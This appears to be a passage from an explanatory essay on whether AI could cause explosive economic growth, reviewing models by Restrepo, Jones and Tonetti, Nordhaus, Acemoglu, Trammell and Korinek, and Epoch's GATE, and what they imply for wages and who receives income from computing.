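Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given and doesn't model mines, chip factories or power plants. Karnofsky's footnote complements his work because it is about what makes computing grow. If Restrepo is right about the value of computing, the economy's long-run growth rate depends on how fast people and machines can produce more computing. Output accelerates in his model only if computing does, so his result doesn't imply explosive growth by itself.

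### Sectors that stay slow

In the 1960s William Baumol noted that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as it did in Beethoven's time, although musicians' wages have risen along with everyone else's. Services whose productivity can't rise become more expensive relative to goods and take up a growing share of spending.

Suppose 100 workers produce goods and care, and people always want equal amounts of both. At first, 50 people do each job and produce 50 units. If productivity in goods doubles, 33 workers can make 67 units of goods while the other 67 provide 67 units of care, so output rises by 33%. The next doubling raises it by 20%, then 11%, then 6%. However good the machines get, output can't go above 100 units of each, because providing 100 units of care would take all 100 workers.

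Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017 and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If f is the fraction of tasks that only people can do, and machines are plentiful everywhere else, the level of output is proportional to:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity between tasks, σ, of 0.5, output quadruples each time f halves, because twice as many people can work on each remaining task and there are half as many tasks limiting output. Automation has to remove 1% of the remaining human tasks each year to produce 2% growth, and about 12% to produce 30% growth. The model can therefore describe two centuries of steady growth despite enormous changes in technology, and it gives a rough idea of how much faster automation would have to be for growth to reach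 30%.

Jones has since developed the idea with Christopher Tonetti under the name "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. The February version gave 5 points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that, by their figures, automation accounts for about half of past growth, mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

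Their forecasts are still modest for the next decade or so. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in one forecast, output is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable after 2100. Their fastest scenario applies Moore's law everywhere and reaches 13% growth by 2040. Jones argues that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert, so growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He still thinks an acceleration is quite possible.

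The best reply is about the speed of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to show that if machines took over 90% of tasks, output would rise about 32-fold, even with a very low elasticity of one-third. If this took ten years, growth would average 41% a year. If people still did a quarter of the tasks, output would rise only eightfold, or 23% a year over the same decade. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of digital workers for the automated tasks, which the current chip shortage rules out.

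Critics and defenders of weak links therefore disagree less than they seem to. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak, accepts much of the argument but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner. Trammell and Korinek add that slow tasks don't necessarily stay slow. As wages rise in the tasks machines can't yet do cheaply, building machines to do them becomes more profitable. New tasks may appear, but people have a finite set of abilities, and machines with all of them could do the new tasks too.

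Karnofsky claimed that growth could become explosive even if digital workers didn't do every job. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, so their number can grow very fast, but consumer goods and services still require people. If machines have a weight of one-third in producing consumption and labour has a weight of two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1, then doubling the machines every two years raises consumption by about 12% a year. If the elasticity is lower, consumption eventually grows only as fast as human labour becomes more productive. Karnofsky seems right about the supply of machines, but people's living standards might rise much more slowly.

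### Nordhaus looks for signs in the data

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposes tests for whether the economy is nearing a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. If it is, productivity should already be growing faster, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up more of the capital stock. Consumers should also be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest.

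He concluded that the singularity was not near, because most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth had slowed, and consumers were not shifting enough of their spending to the goods that were getting cheaper. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity was still at least a century away on those trends.

Nordhaus's tests are a good check on claims that ordinary computers were already transforming growth, but they are less useful as an early warning. In Hanson's simplest model, growth stays at 4.3% until computers become cheap enough to replace people, then jumps to 45%, and no one could predict the jump from the earlier growth figures. The tests would still be worth repeating, because some of the indicators should move first if automation spread more gradually, and Nordhaus's data ended before large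 language models came into wide use.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

About 20% of work, weighted by its importance in the economy, consists of tasks that AI can do or help with. Within ten years, companies could profitably use AI for 23% of those tasks, which would cut the total cost of each by about 14%. He thought the 14% figure was probably too high, because the early experiments that measured the savings covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

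The multiplication is sound and follows from Hulten's theorem, but all three inputs describe AI as it was at the time. If companies used AI for every exposed task instead of 23% of them, the gain would be 2.9%. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with other published estimates of the inputs and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

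Trammell and Korinek point out a larger omission, which is that Acemoglu's study, like many others, covers AI's effect on production but not on research. The study isn't meant to describe an economy in which machines do all the work, so it doesn't contradict Hanson or Restrepo. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable starting point for what the AI of 2024 could do in a decade, but some AI researchers have largely stopped writing their own code, which is evidence that at least one group of tasks has already changed more than he assumed.

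### Models that include research

Research can make growth accelerate instead of merely becoming faster. Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple condition for this:

r + d > 1

Here r measures returns to research, as it did for chips, but for the economy's overall productivity. The other term, d, measures how much output rises when the economy doubles all the inputs it can make more of. If output also doubles, d is 1.

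Estimates for the whole American economy put r at about a third, compared with 5 for chips. Today machines and buildings are the main inputs that reinvestment can increase, and d is also about a third. Together r and d add up to two-thirds, so growth doesn't accelerate. If digital workers and robots could replace all labour, only natural resources would be fixed. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, so d would be about 0.95. The sum of r and d would then be nearly 1.3, and growth would speed up until something else became scarce.

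Automating research alone would raise growth less. Trammell and Korinek find, using the same estimate of r, that it would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. A burst of rapid progress could still come first. They estimate that the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million digital researchers at 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly as many as there are human researchers, and that the number of digital researchers the chips could run doubles about every ten months.

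*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of research in one model. Advances in software and hardware, for example, speed up research on each other, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

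In practice, something outside the model would limit growth before then. Bottlenecks don't prevent the acceleration in the model if automation advances fast enough. But the assumption about software research matters a lot. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which Davidson co-wrote, gives only about a 50% chance that software research could keep accelerating by itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether the combined feedback is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating that condition, with the economic feedback included, as future work.

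Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes closest to a model of the loop in Karnofsky's footnote. It has three parts:

1. Investment in chips, factories, data centres and research increases the supply of computing and makes AI software more efficient.
2. More computing for training lets AI do a larger fraction of tasks, and more computing for running it provides more digital workers for each task.
3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output, and part of the output goes back into the first step.

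In GATE, expanding production quickly costs extra. Users can limit energy and natural resources, and can choose how well one task can replace another and whether displaced workers find other jobs. Because the results depend on these choices, GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

The model probably makes the loop run too smoothly. In its basic form, a single planner who knows the future decides how much to invest, so nobody holds back for fear of building too much, as memory makers have. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which should slow investment. The model also has no separate category for manual work, although robots for mines and factories may arrive well after AI can do office work. But it leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which biases its growth estimates downward.

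### What happens to wages

Hanson and Restrepo both conclude that wages end up tied to the value of the computing that could do the same job. Wages collapse in Hanson's analysis but hold up in Restrepo's because the two expect computing to be worth different amounts.

Suppose the computing needed to replace an accountant costs $2,000 a year to supply but can earn $60,000 a year doing other work. An employer would have to pay $60,000 to rent it, so a human accountant could still earn that much. The $58,000 gap is a strong incentive to build more computers. In Restrepo's model, there is always more for extra computing to do, so it remains just as valuable and the accountant's wage doesn't fall. In Hanson's, extra computing becomes less valuable until it rents for only what it costs to supply. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, by half every two years, and might drop below what a person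 needs to live on.

Restrepo proves that workers as a group can't lose in his model. A small group could always move to a zone without AI, produce exactly what they did before and earn their old wages. Since a competitive economy already uses them at least as productively, total wages must be at least as high outside the zone. This doesn't protect every worker, and it fails if production needs something scarce besides computing and people, such as land, because the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for it. (Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise.)

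Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as local workers leave wages unchanged once investors have supplied the extra workplaces. If their skills differ, local workers gain on average, though some lose. But if land is scarce and robots can replace people perfectly, technology that improves only the robots lowers wages. Wages can also fall if investors move equipment from human workers to robots. Trammell and Korinek also describe a scenario from an earlier paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while automation is partial, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then fall as machines take over the last of them.

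People might also pay for human service for its own sake. In Hanson's example with some jobs reserved for humans, the weight of human labour drops from 0.25 to 0.05. If this happened overnight, wages would fall by 80%. But they would then grow almost as fast as the economy, about 30% a year, and recover the loss in five and a half years.

Wages also depend on whether software or computing becomes available first. If the software exists but computing is scarce, companies use it first for jobs that need little computing. Restrepo finds that total wages then rise smoothly, while individual occupations have temporary setbacks. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough can replace an occupation almost at once, and wages in that occupation can drop suddenly. A shortage of memory chips would therefore protect many office workers for a while. Automating mining and factory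 work depends instead on better robots and software, so wages there might hold up longer but then fall faster.

### Who gains from the computers

Even if wages rose, they would become a small part of total income. Restrepo's formula gives a rough idea of how quickly. If each worker counts as 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's 3.6 billion workers provide about 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s, after allowing for their working hours. Twenty million B200s, about a year's output of AI chips, provide 5% of that. If the stock of computing started at that level and doubled every year, labour's share of income would fall below half in the fifth year and below 10% in the eighth. At 10^17 FLOP/s per worker, reaching those levels would take nearly seven years longer. The formula applies only once AI can do all essential work, and it leaves out income from other machines and land.

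The rest would go to the owners of computers. Hanson notes that people could become much richer even as wages collapsed, provided they kept a constant share of all capital. This is true on average, but someone who owned no shares, land or pension would get none of these gains. The owners' share may also grow over time, because people who live on investment income tend to save more of their income than people who live on wages.

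Once chips were plentiful and competition had removed today's large profits on them, more of the gain would go to the people who buy what digital workers produce. Some would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as good copper deposits or land near a power supply. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the income from computing to pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource and share its returns.
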